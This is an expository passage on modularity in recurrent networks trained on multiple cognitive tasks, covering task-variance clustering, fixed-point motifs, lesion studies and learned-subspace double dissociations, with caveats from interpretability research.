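$$h_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,h_t+\gamma\,f\big(W_{\text{rec}}h_t+W_{\text{in}}u_t+b+\text{noise}\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of hidden neuron activations at step *t*, and $u_t$ is the vector of inputs. $W_{\text{in}}$ contains the weights from the inputs, and $W_{\text{rec}}$ contains the weights among the hidden neurons. With γ = 0.2, each neuron's new activation is 80% of its old activation plus 20% of what its inputs currently produce.

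The main network of Yang and colleagues has 256 hidden neurons. Its tasks imitate experiments in which a monkey stares at a point on a screen and then moves its eyes to a target. A fixation input stays at 1 while the network must not respond, and in most tasks the network should respond when this input drops to 0. Stimuli arrive through two rings of 32 input neurons, one for each of two modalities (kinds of stimulus, such as motion and colour). Each neuron in a ring is most active for a particular stimulus direction. Another 20 inputs form a one-hot task cue. The network responds through a ring of 32 output neurons, and a response counts as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, which a random direction would do one time in five.

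The table describes some of the tasks.

| Task | What the network receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Go | One stimulus, then the signal to respond | The direction of the stimulus |
| Delayed go | A brief stimulus, a delay, then the signal | The remembered direction |
| Anti | The same as in go | The opposite direction |
| Delayed anti | The same as in delayed go | The opposite of the remembered direction |
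| Decision 1 | Two stimuli at once, in modality 1 only | The direction of the stronger one |
| Context decision 1 | Two stimuli at once, each in both modalities | The direction of the one that is stronger in modality 1 |
| Context decision 2 | The same as in context decision 1 | The direction of the one that is stronger in modality 2 |

The tasks overlap by design. Delayed go adds a memory requirement to go, and delayed anti also requires a reversal. The one-hot cues don't encode these relationships, because any two of them differ by the same amount.

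The tasks came up in random order during training, but Yang and colleagues showed the two context tasks five times as often as the others. Otherwise, the network ignored the cue and added the two modalities. This shortcut is right on every trial in which the modalities favour the same stimulus and on half of those in which they conflict, or about 75% of trials overall.

### Grouping neurons by task variance

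To measure a neuron's involvement in a task, Yang and colleagues run the trained network on many stimuli with the neurons' noise turned off. The task variance of neuron *i* in task *A* is

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A)=\Big\langle \operatorname{Var}_j\big[r_i(j,t)\big]\Big\rangle_t$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the neuron's activation at time *t* of trial *j*. The variance compares trials with different stimuli, and the angle brackets average it over time, leaving out the period before any stimulus appears. A high value means that the neuron's activity depends on the stimulus during that task.

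They then divide each neuron's variances by its largest one. A neuron with variances of 0.04 in go, 0.04 in delayed go and 0.002 in anti gets the profile 1, 1, 0.05, as would a neuron whose variances were all half as large. The profile shows which tasks a neuron takes part in, but not how strongly.

Task variance also misses neurons that are active throughout one task but respond identically to every stimulus. Such neurons could be essential for selecting which task the network performs, but their task variance is zero, and the analysis excludes neurons whose total variance is close to zero.

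Each remaining neuron has a profile of 20 numbers, and k-means sorts the profiles into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, Yang and colleagues try every value from 2 to 30 and calculate a silhouette score for each neuron:

$$s_i=1-\frac{d_{i,\text{intra}}}{d_{i,\text{inter}}}$$

The numerator is the neuron's average distance from the others in its cluster, and the denominator is its average distance from the neurons in the nearest other cluster. The formula applies when the first distance is smaller. The search selects the number of clusters that gives the highest average score. Since it starts at 2, it cannot return a single cluster containing all the neurons. A result of two clusters may therefore mean that there are no real clusters.

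Yang and colleagues report about 15 clusters in the network they describe most fully, although their diagrams label only 12. They derived the clusters from the neurons' activity without using the connections between neurons, so the clusters aren't communities in the graph-theoretic sense.

### What the clusters matched

Yang and colleagues lesioned each cluster by setting its neurons' outgoing weights to zero, then tested all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks, and two others for decisions, one in each modality. Another was active in decisions between stimuli, whether the stimuli were simultaneous or separated by a delay. When they calculated variance separately for each phase of a trial, they also found a cluster active mainly during the response.

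For pairs of tasks, they use the fractional task variance:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)-\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)+\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

This value is 1 for a neuron involved only in task A, −1 for one involved only in B, and 0 for one equally involved in both. The 20 tasks form 190 pairs, and the pairs' distributions of the value fell roughly into five types.

| Distribution of FTV | Example | What it suggests |
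|---|---|---|
| Peaks at both ends | Decision 1 and anti | Mostly separate neurons |
| Strongly skewed to one side | Delayed decision 1 and decision 1 | The neurons for one task include those for the other |
| One broad peak around 0 | Decision 1 and context decision 1 | Overlapping neurons |
| Peaks at both ends and at 0 | Context decisions 1 and 2 | A private group for each task and a shared group |
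| Many neurons at the ends, the rest spread between | Two tasks that compare categories | Some private neurons and some mixed ones |

Within one network, two tasks can therefore use nearly separate sets of neurons, share many neurons, or be nested, with the neurons used for one task among those used for the other. A value near 0 shows that a neuron's activity varies about equally in both tasks, but the neuron may still play a different role in each.

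Yang and colleagues tested the two context decision tasks more closely. They put a neuron in group 1 if more than 90% of its variance across the two tasks came from context decision 1, and in group 2 if more than 90% came from context decision 2. Neurons with between 40% and 60% from each task formed a shared group. Lesioning group 1 made the network fail at context decision 1 but left the other decision tasks intact, and lesioning group 2 did the same for context decision 2. Lesioning the shared group damaged all the decision tasks.

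This is a clear double dissociation, and the weights suggest how it works. Modality 1 feeds group 1 strongly but not group 2. The cue for context decision 2 silences group 1 through strong negative weights, so only modality 2 can reach the shared group, through group 2. The shared group then makes the decision.

The separation is more impressive because the two tasks receive the same stimuli and share their outputs, but the relevant information for each task still arrives through a different input ring. The private groups here fit the pattern that Csordás and colleagues had found, in which separation followed the layout of the inputs more than the similarity of the operations.

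### Softplus, tanh and the disappearing clusters

The main network used softplus, $f(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive and has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues also trained 256 networks with different activation functions, architectures, starting weights and penalties to see whether the clusters depended on these choices.

The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or retanh (tanh with negative values set to zero) had two clusters, the fewest the method could return. In the tanh networks, the distribution of fractional task variance for most pairs of tasks had a single narrow peak, so nearly every neuron took part in both tasks to a similar degree.

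The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because only gated networks (GRUs), and none of the simpler recurrent networks, learned all 20 tasks with tanh or retanh. Architecture had little effect among the softplus and ReLU networks, though, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues describe the important property as saturation, meaning that tanh and retanh level off while softplus and ReLU keep rising. They leave the reason open. Driscoll and colleagues instead emphasise sign. They argue that a network keeps computations from interfering by placing them in orthogonal (perpendicular) subspaces. Two patterns of activity *p* and *q* are orthogonal when

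$$\sum_i p_iq_i=0$$

If activations can be negative, the terms of the dot product can cancel, as they do for (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two directions in the rewired six-neuron network. If all activations are zero or positive, the terms can't cancel, so the dot product is zero only when no neuron is active in both patterns. In that case, two computations must use different neurons for their activity patterns to be orthogonal.

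A positive network could avoid this by adding a constant to every activation. For instance, $h_1=5+x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=5+x_1-x_2$ stay positive for small inputs and still represent the two inputs along diagonals. But the constant keeps both neurons always active. Driscoll and colleagues penalised activity during training, which discourages that solution.

The two explanations predict different results for retanh, which is never negative but does saturate. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with non-negative activation functions, including retanh, had sparse variance profiles, with many values close to zero. In the earlier study, most retanh networks behaved like tanh networks. The studies used different penalties and measures, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other, but neither explanation fits all of them. Penalties on activity also had little effect on the number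 of clusters in the earlier study, which suggests that the penalty for being active isn't the whole reason.

Computation in tanh networks may be only partly shared across tasks, even though their neurons don't form clusters. Driscoll and colleagues found that these networks grouped similar parts of tasks together much as other networks did, but the groups didn't line up with single neurons. Saha and colleagues search for this kind of structure, in which modules are made of directions rather than single neurons.

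Clusters also appear in networks with more realistic neurons. In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) trained networks whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, called spikes. The networks learned twelve tasks, six types in each of two modalities. The paper describes both specialised clusters and clusters with mixed roles. Its stimuli were single numbers instead of directions on a ring, so the experiment is not an exact replication.

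### Fixed points and dynamical motifs

Task variance shows when neurons take part, but not what they compute. To find that out, Driscoll and colleagues studied how the hidden activity changes while the inputs stay constant. They encoded each modality as two numbers, proportional to the sine and cosine of the direction, and dropped the five tasks that this format couldn't represent, leaving fifteen.

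At a fixed point, the update leaves the hidden activity unchanged. The slopes of the update around that point determine how nearby activity changes. In a network with one neuron that follows $h_{t+1}=\lambda h_t$, the fixed point is 0. With λ = 0.5, any other activation shrinks towards 0 and its value is lost. With λ = 1, the activation keeps whatever value it has, so the network can store that value. With λ = 2, the activation moves away from 0 ever faster. In a larger network, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes have the same effect as λ and can differ between directions.

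Different arrangements of fixed points can therefore carry out different sub-functions. The networks used a ring of approximate fixed points, called a ring attractor, to remember a direction. Activity near the ring moves onto it and stays at one place, which represents the remembered direction. The networks used two separate stable points to remember which of two categories a stimulus belonged to. An unstable point can implement a decision by pushing activity to one side or the other. Driscoll and colleagues call such a pattern a dynamical motif when it recurs wherever the network performs the same computation.

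They tested for sharing by gradually changing the input from one task's cue to another's:

$$u(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,u_1+\alpha\,u_2$$

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability didn't change, they counted it as the same fixed point in both tasks.

One network was trained on two tasks that required it to remember a stimulus and then respond in the same direction (MemoryPro) or the opposite direction (MemoryAnti). While the stimulus was present, the network's activity moved toward different stable points in the two tasks. Afterwards, the activity in both tasks lay on the same ring, at a position that depended on the direction of the coming response. The network therefore reversed the direction in MemoryAnti before storing it, and needed only one memory for both tasks.

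Other pairs of tasks didn't share a motif. Between a delayed anti task and a task requiring an immediate response towards the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped and its stability changed. As Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, the test is better at finding shared motifs than at ruling them out, because a different path between the two cues might have given a smooth change.

### Lesioning the delayed-response cluster

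Driscoll and colleagues used a network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on fifteen tasks, in their lesion experiments. They calculated each neuron's variance in every period of every task, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response, and then clustered the neurons and the task periods. One cluster of neurons varied most during responses that followed a delay.

MemoryPro shows what this cluster contributes. In an intact network trained on that task alone, the stimulus moves the activity to a point that depends on the stimulus direction, and when the stimulus disappears, the activity settles on the ring. The ring lies in directions that the output weights cancel, so different points on it produce the same output and the network does not respond yet, as the task requires. When the fixation input falls to 0, the ring tilts into directions that affect the output, and the network responds.

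Driscoll and colleagues then silenced the delayed-response cluster in the fifteen-task network for the whole trial. During the stimulus, the activity still moved to almost the same fixed point as before, but during the response, the ring barely tilted towards the output directions, and performance fell. The same thing happened in MemoryAnti. Silencing the cluster seems to have impaired the network's ability to turn a stored direction into a response, since it still processed the stimulus almost normally. Tasks without a delayed response were unaffected.

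They report six such lesions. The table gives an example of a task that each one impaired and a task that it spared.

| Sub-function of the lesioned neurons | Impaired | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Responding after a delay | MemoryPro | ReactPro (immediate response) |
| Reversing a stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Processing modality 1 | Decision in modality 1 | Decision in modality 2 |
| Processing modality 2 | Decision in modality 2 | Decision in modality 1 |
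| Remembering a category | Category matching | Decision in modality 1 |
| Remembering a continuous value | Decision in modality 1 | Category matching |

The two modality lesions form a double dissociation, and so do the two memory lesions. The memory pair is stronger evidence of internal structure because memories, unlike modalities, don't have their own input neurons.

These six are examples, and Driscoll and colleagues claim only that some clusters behave this way. For each memory lesion they also combined two neighbouring clusters, since the boundary between clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold. The lesions are convincing because they both reduce performance on the expected tasks and change the fixed points in the expected period of the trial.

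### Modules for sub-functions

No cluster in the table belongs to a single task. MemoryPro needs the neurons for delayed responses, and MemoryAnti needs both those and the neurons for reversal. Dividing the neurons by task would therefore miss these modules, but dividing them by sub-function can describe them, provided that each neuron belongs wholly to one module. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) calls this condition the "modular hypothesis" and notes that it conflicts with another view of how brains are organised.

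A few clusters look like task modules. A task that requires an immediate anti response and two tasks that compare successive stimuli each had a task period that didn't group with any other. Driscoll and colleagues explain that these computations are too distinctive for other tasks to reuse. The network can have a part for one task when no other task needs that sub-function.

If the parts really are sub-functions, the network should be able to recombine them. Yang and colleagues tested this by mixing the task cues. Delayed go minus go should leave something like "remember", and adding it to anti should produce delayed anti:

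$$\text{anti}+(\text{delayed go}-\text{go})\approx\text{delayed anti}$$

With this combined cue, the network performed delayed anti well, but other combinations failed. The same approach worked for a delayed context decision but not for a task that required matching two stimuli, although the cues of three related tasks should have provided the parts it needed.

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on only two tasks, one that required the reversal and one that required the memory. They froze all the weights except those from a new cue, then trained the networks on MemoryAnti. These networks learned it about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all fourteen other tasks. Networks whose first two tasks lacked the reversal learned more slowly and less reliably. They had to form a new motif for the reversal but still reused the one for memory.

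These experiments support reuse more directly than the lesion experiments do, because the network can perform a new task without any change to its recurrent weights. They don't show that the reused parts consist of separate neurons. Yang and colleagues point out that linearly mixing the activity of a clustered network would remove the clusters while preserving the relationships between tasks.

### The wiring among the clusters

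A search for communities in the recurrent weights might miss these clusters. Liu, Khona and colleagues, in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, report that ordinary training on this kind of battery produces functional clusters without anatomical modularity. In *Growing Brains*, another version of the work, anatomical modularity means that neurons in the same functional cluster are close together and strongly connected. Functional and anatomical clusters emerged together when training also used a method designed to encourage brain-like modularity.

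The context-decision circuit shows one way that wiring can hide a cluster. Yang and colleagues found that Groups 1 and 2 each excited themselves and inhibited the other, but they measured this only between neurons whose preferred directions differed by less than 30°. Averaging over every pair would have mixed in connections between neurons that respond to different directions. In a graph that uses absolute weights, the strong inhibition between the groups will also count toward grouping them together.

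This matters for studies that use the modularity score *Q* to test when modules emerge. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks on different numbers of tasks from the battery and calculated *Q* from the absolute recurrent weights. With 64 or 32 hidden neurons, the number of tasks had no clear effect on *Q*. With 25 or 16, *Q* rose with the number of tasks, and with 16, networks trained on three tasks scored well below the rest.

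They interpret this as an adaptation that lets small networks reuse limited circuits. However, the effect appeared only in networks too small to learn the tasks well, so a high *Q* might partly reflect unsuccessful learning. A stronger test would lesion the communities and compare networks that had reached the same accuracy.

Wu and Gu also varied how the network acquired its connections. Some networks of 84 neurons began with no connections and gained ten after every 500 batches of training, up to 800. Others had all 800 from the start. The growing networks had higher *Q* than the others, whether new connections favoured nearby neurons, formed at random, or followed a mixture of the two rules. The experiment varied when connections appeared rather than when tasks did.

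The preprint *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* directly tests how the order of tasks affects modularity. Networks that learned several tasks were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the networks' capacity. Modularity was highest in networks that learned the tasks in stages, and these networks also performed better after selective pruning of their connections.

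Learning in stages doesn't always give each task more private neurons. Yang and colleagues trained networks on tasks one after another, using a technique that discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks need. Most neurons took part about equally in the two context decisions, and the private groups nearly disappeared. Networks trained in the same order without the technique kept the three groups, so protecting old weights, rather than the order, seems to have caused the mixing. A study of staged learning should report both wiring and activity, since one can become more modular while the other becomes more mixed.

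### How far the choice of tasks determines the modules

The researchers built these tasks from a short list of elements, and the clusters largely match that list. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the modules result from the modular structure of the tasks, although the training method may also play a part. In The Transmitter's report on the study, a researcher named Shine similarly cautions that what such networks learn is "highly input-dependent".

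The trial format favours certain modules too. Inputs change abruptly between periods, and many tasks have the same sequence of stimulus, delay and response. Separate mechanisms for these periods are an efficient solution, and measuring variance by period makes them easy to see. A task with continuously changing inputs, such as following a moving target, may not divide into periods. Driscoll and colleagues note that their fixed-point analysis may not suit such tasks.

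Still, the experimental design alone doesn't explain the sharing. The cues contain no information about which tasks are similar, and untrained networks with the same inputs had much less of the shared structure. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain it either, since the sharing persisted in networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise. A large network could have kept a separate memory for every task, as the double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues kept two adders. One difference is that the memory tasks all use the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs, so the network can use one memory for all of them without first learning to route information to it.

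Networks trained on a different set of tasks divide differently. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five tasks about choosing between options. During the cue period, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, and the cues that distinguished them became mostly redundant. The fifth task, which presented its options in sequence and needed working memory, used a nearly orthogonal subspace. The main division again followed a difference that the experimenters had built into the tasks.

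A useful control would keep the inputs, cues and outputs of the original battery but give each task an arbitrary rule for converting stimulus directions into responses, so that the tasks shared little beyond reading a stimulus and producing a response. If several of these tasks still relied on the same intermediate clusters, training itself would be favouring shared parts. If the clusters disappeared, they would more likely have come from what the original tasks have in common.

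## Modules made of directions instead of neurons

In most of their tanh networks, Yang and colleagues found no clear clusters of neurons, because nearly every neuron took part in nearly every task. The tasks in such a network may share mechanisms, or they may use separate directions in the space of hidden activity, none of which lines up with a single neuron. Driscoll and colleagues suspected this second kind of separation, and Saha and colleagues developed a way to look for it.

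### Lesioning a direction

The rewired six-neuron network has $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$, and its outputs are half the sum and half the difference of the two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same hidden activity new coordinates:

$$z=Th,\qquad T=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_1=\sqrt2\,x_1,\quad z_2=-\sqrt2\,x_2$$

We lesion a direction by setting its coordinate to zero, rotating back to the original axes, and running the rest of the network. The table shows the results for $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$.

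| Lesion | $y_1$ (task A) | $y_2$ (task B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Direction $z_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Direction $z_2$ | 3 | 0 |

The rotated directions separate the two tasks completely, but a rotation isn't always enough. Suppose $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, with outputs $y_1=h_1-h_2$ and $y_2=h_2$. The activity moves along (1, 0) when $x_1$ changes and along (1, 1) when $x_2$ changes. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no two perpendicular directions separate the tasks completely. The coordinates $z_1=h_1-h_2=x_1$ and $z_2=h_2=x_2$ do separate them, because the map from $h$ to $z$ skews the space instead of only rotating it.

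### Mixed selectivity and superposition

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on several variables or tasks. Both hidden neurons in the rewired network have mixed selectivity, although the tasks are fully separable. Mixed selectivity can also be an artefact of what the experimenter measures. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) describes neurons that each encode one of three related objects. The neurons for the third object appear to respond to both of the others if the experimenter knows about only those two.

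Superposition means that features share dimensions, typically because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Erasing one feature's direction then removes a quarter of the signal for each of the other two.

Superposition doesn't determine whether tasks are separable either. A network could pack a hundred features for task A into one 50-dimensional subspace and a hundred for task B into another. The features within each subspace would interfere with one another, but lesioning one subspace could still leave the other task intact. Saha and colleagues therefore treat functional modularity as a separate, causal question and test it with double dissociation.

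### Three families of maps

Their method applies a matrix *T* to a layer's hidden activity *h* and divides the resulting coordinates into three blocks:

$$z=Th=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are the subspaces for tasks A and B. The residual, $z_{\text{res}}$, holds everything else, so the method doesn't have to assign all the activity to one task or the other.

They compare three families of maps:

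- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
- An *orthogonal* map rotates the space and preserves all lengths and angles, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- An *invertible* map can also stretch and skew the space, as long as it can be undone. A limit on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, restricts how much it can distort the activity.

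The families are nested because every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is invertible. The most restricted family that separates two tasks therefore shows how the network arranges them.

For recurrent networks, the researchers freeze the network and train *T* together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A),y^A\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B),y^B\big)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

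Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and the last term keeps *T* within its family. The objective rewards each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task. Because it doesn't reward damage from lesions, the lesions test something it didn't directly train.

The test isn't fully independent, though, because Saha and colleagues estimated how much selective damage the lesions would do every 100 passes and kept the version of *T* with the highest estimate. The more flexible maps also started with an advantage, since the orthogonal map began from a ranking of neurons by task variance and the invertible map began from the trained orthogonal one.

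### The double dissociation index

To lesion a subspace, Saha and colleagues apply *T* at every time step, set the block to zero, apply $T^{-1}$, and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 new trials of each task and combine the results into a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\{0,\ \min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\}$$

Here $s_A$ is the accuracy that task A loses under the lesion aimed at it, and $c_A$ is the accuracy that task B loses under the same lesion. For the lesion aimed at task B, $s_B$ is the loss on task B and $c_B$ is the loss on task A. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one. In the invented double dissociation from the discussion of lesions, the intended losses were 46 and 42 points and both unintended losses were 2 points, so the index is 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40, compared with 0 for the community that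 mattered for everything.

Saha and colleagues describe the index as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation, but it usually stays lower because a lesioned network can still get some answers right by guessing. If a network gets 87% right on a two-choice task and a lesion reduces it to guessing, the index can't exceed 0.37. Values from different tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Separate directions in recurrent networks

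Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from the battery of Yang and colleagues. They then tried to separate two tasks with little in common: anti, which requires a response opposite to a stimulus, and decision 1, which requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the index for each method.

| How the method divides the activity | Softplus | Tanh |
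|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best learned permutation | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, groups of neurons were enough to show a strong dissociation. In the tanh network, 30% of the neurons varied mostly with one of the two tasks, but silencing them impaired performance on the other task too much. Rotating the axes revealed a dissociation that no grouping of neurons had shown. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' suspicion that tanh networks have functional structure that doesn't line up with neurons.

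The comparison also removes a complication from the earlier study, in which only gated networks learned all 20 tasks with tanh. Here both networks had the same simple recurrent design and scored above 95% on all 11 tasks, so architecture can't explain why the tanh network lacked specialised neurons. But the results for the invertible map are probably somewhat optimistic, because they match the best scores from a search over subspace sizes and condition-number limits.

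In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals, with a cue indicating which one to report. Permutations and orthogonal maps gave an index near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Invertible maps with 15 dimensions per subspace averaged 0.28, close to the limit of about 0.37 for this task. The two decisions therefore seem to use separable directions that aren't perpendicular, unless the search for a rotation repeatedly missed better solutions. Perpendicular subspaces, which Driscoll and colleagues emphasise, would then be only one way for a network to keep computations separate.

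Saha and colleagues also found the single directions that best predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals. The two directions were almost perpendicular and explained about 77% and 76% of the variance in their respective signals. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that a direction can carry information about a variable even when the network barely depends on that direction.

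### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained *T* on pairs of inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. Two pictures might show the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. Training pulls matching pictures together in the subspace for the feature they share and pushes other pictures away.

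They tested the maps on 10,000 new pictures, which showed 100 scenes each rendered in 100 styles. Each picture therefore has 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. For style, they took each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and found the share with the same style. They then divided this by the share with the same style among its 99 nearest neighbours in the content subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. They calculated the ratio for content in the same way. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer.

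| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models followed this pattern, but ResNets did not. Even with invertible maps, both of their ratios stayed below 1.3. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate.

Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They paired each sentence with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammar but different words. The score is the fraction of a subspace's retrieval accuracy that is lost when the other subspace is used instead, so 0 means no separation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the three, the scores for syntax and meaning were both 0 with permutations, 0.85 and 0.48 with orthogonal maps, and 0.95 and 0.79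 with invertible maps. The researchers point out that the result for meaning is less surprising because paraphrases often share words. The sentences with the same grammar shared very few.

None of these image and language experiments involved a lesion. The evidence comes from retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes the functions as dissociating when the subspaces are removed. The retrieval results show that a linear map can separate the information, but not that the models use the two subspaces for different functions. The motion and colour directions are a reason not to infer the second from the first. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose removing the content subspace to see whether a model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

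### Could the map manufacture the separation?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The map matches parts of the network's hidden state to steps of the algorithm. The paper tests a match by replacing one part with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

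The problem also occurs in practice. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues achieved nearly perfect matches in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. Limiting *T* to linear maps therefore helps guard against false matches, but a 256 × 256 matrix still has 65,536 entries to adjust.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether this flexibility could explain their results:

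- They tried to separate tasks that overlap. Decision 1 shares its comparison of stimuli with two other tasks, one that adds a delay and one that adds a context cue. Across all the settings they tried, the index never exceeded 0.052 with softplus or 0.002 with tanh.
- In the motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The learned maps averaged 0.261 and the random ones 0.0009.
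- They retrained the maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.010, and no retrained map matched the original for its network.
- They shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base. Both ratios fell to about 1.
- They tried to separate the exact content of a picture from its category, using digits drawn in 100 styles. Since the content determines the category, this should fail, and it did.

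These controls are good evidence that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. The overlapping tasks are especially useful, because a method that finds modules where none exist should have found them there too. But a low index doesn't show that two tasks share everything. The delayed task could have its own directions for memory, and damaging them would harm only that task. The index would still be zero unless damaging some other directions harmed only the other task.

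The image results need more caution because some of the invertible maps had condition numbers around 10,000, meaning they stretched some directions about 10,000 times more than others. Nearest-neighbour retrieval depends on distances, so a map can improve the retrieval score by magnifying small differences that the model may barely use. This kind of stretching doesn't affect lesion results, because lesions set the whole block to zero.

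### Directions that combine unused parts

A learned direction can also combine real information in a way the network never does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one input into a run on another. A patched direction can appear to control the output when it combines one component that tracks the input but doesn't affect the output and another that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

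The same thing can happen with lesions. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons. On every input, $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$, and the output is $y=2h_2+h_3=x$. Only $h_3$ contributes to the output, so silencing $h_1$ or $h_2$ changes nothing. But removing the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the activations to $x/2$, $-x/2$ and $x$, so the output becomes $-x+x=0$. The lesion eliminates the output by making $h_2$ nonzero, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the removed direction.

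Random maps and shuffled answers can't rule this out, because they don't test the learned directions. A more direct check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeat the test. In the example, that leaves only $h_2$, and the apparent effect disappears.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the training objective can also exaggerate a subspace's importance. In patching experiments on fourteen language models, copying a learned direction often changed the output more than copying the whole hidden state. This can happen because the effects of perpendicular parts of the hidden state approximately add up. If one part changes the output by +3 and the rest changes it by −2, the whole changes it by only +1. An objective that rewards larger effects will select the part that gives +3.

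Just before the output, directions trained in this way had larger effects than the whole state in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where that was possible. The excess remained on new examples because the same exaggerated shift carried over to them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, the typical error was 3%.

These findings show that held-out trials aren't enough to validate a learned subspace. They don't apply directly to the work of Saha and colleagues, who set subspaces to zero instead of copying them and didn't optimize *T* for the size of the lesion's effect. It would be useful to add a test that copies each subspace's activity from one trial to another and compares the effect with that of copying the whole hidden state.

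### The residual

Saha and colleagues also lesioned the residual in the motion and colour networks. The table gives average accuracy across the ten networks.

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Removing the residual lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so it contains or supports something both tasks depend on. The network therefore has both separable parts and a shared part, and a clean double dissociation between two subspaces doesn't mean that they account for everything the network uses for the tasks.

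In the experiment that tried to separate content from category, the residual retained more information about style than either trained subspace. This makes sense because the objective did not train those subspaces to represent style. Saha and colleagues do not establish how the residual is organised.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found a double dissociation between subspaces in small transformers. They trained the models to predict sequences generated by hidden tasks, such as rolls of a biased die whose probabilities the model had to infer. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and many rare ones supplied the rest. With enough rare tasks, the models could also handle tasks they had never seen.

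Yan and colleagues subtracted the overall average hidden state from the average during each common task. The resulting directions span one subspace. They then used optimisation to find a second, perpendicular subspace that mattered for unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how much each lesion increased the prediction error, where 100% means the lesion removed all the benefit of seeing the earlier part of the sequence.

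| Type of sequence | Common-task subspace: common / new tasks | Perpendicular subspace: common / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

Lesioning random subspaces of the same size had an effect of 3% or less. However, when Yan and colleagues lesioned the perpendicular subspace, they subtracted more than the whole component, which pushed the activity past zero, so the figures may overstate the effect of removing it.

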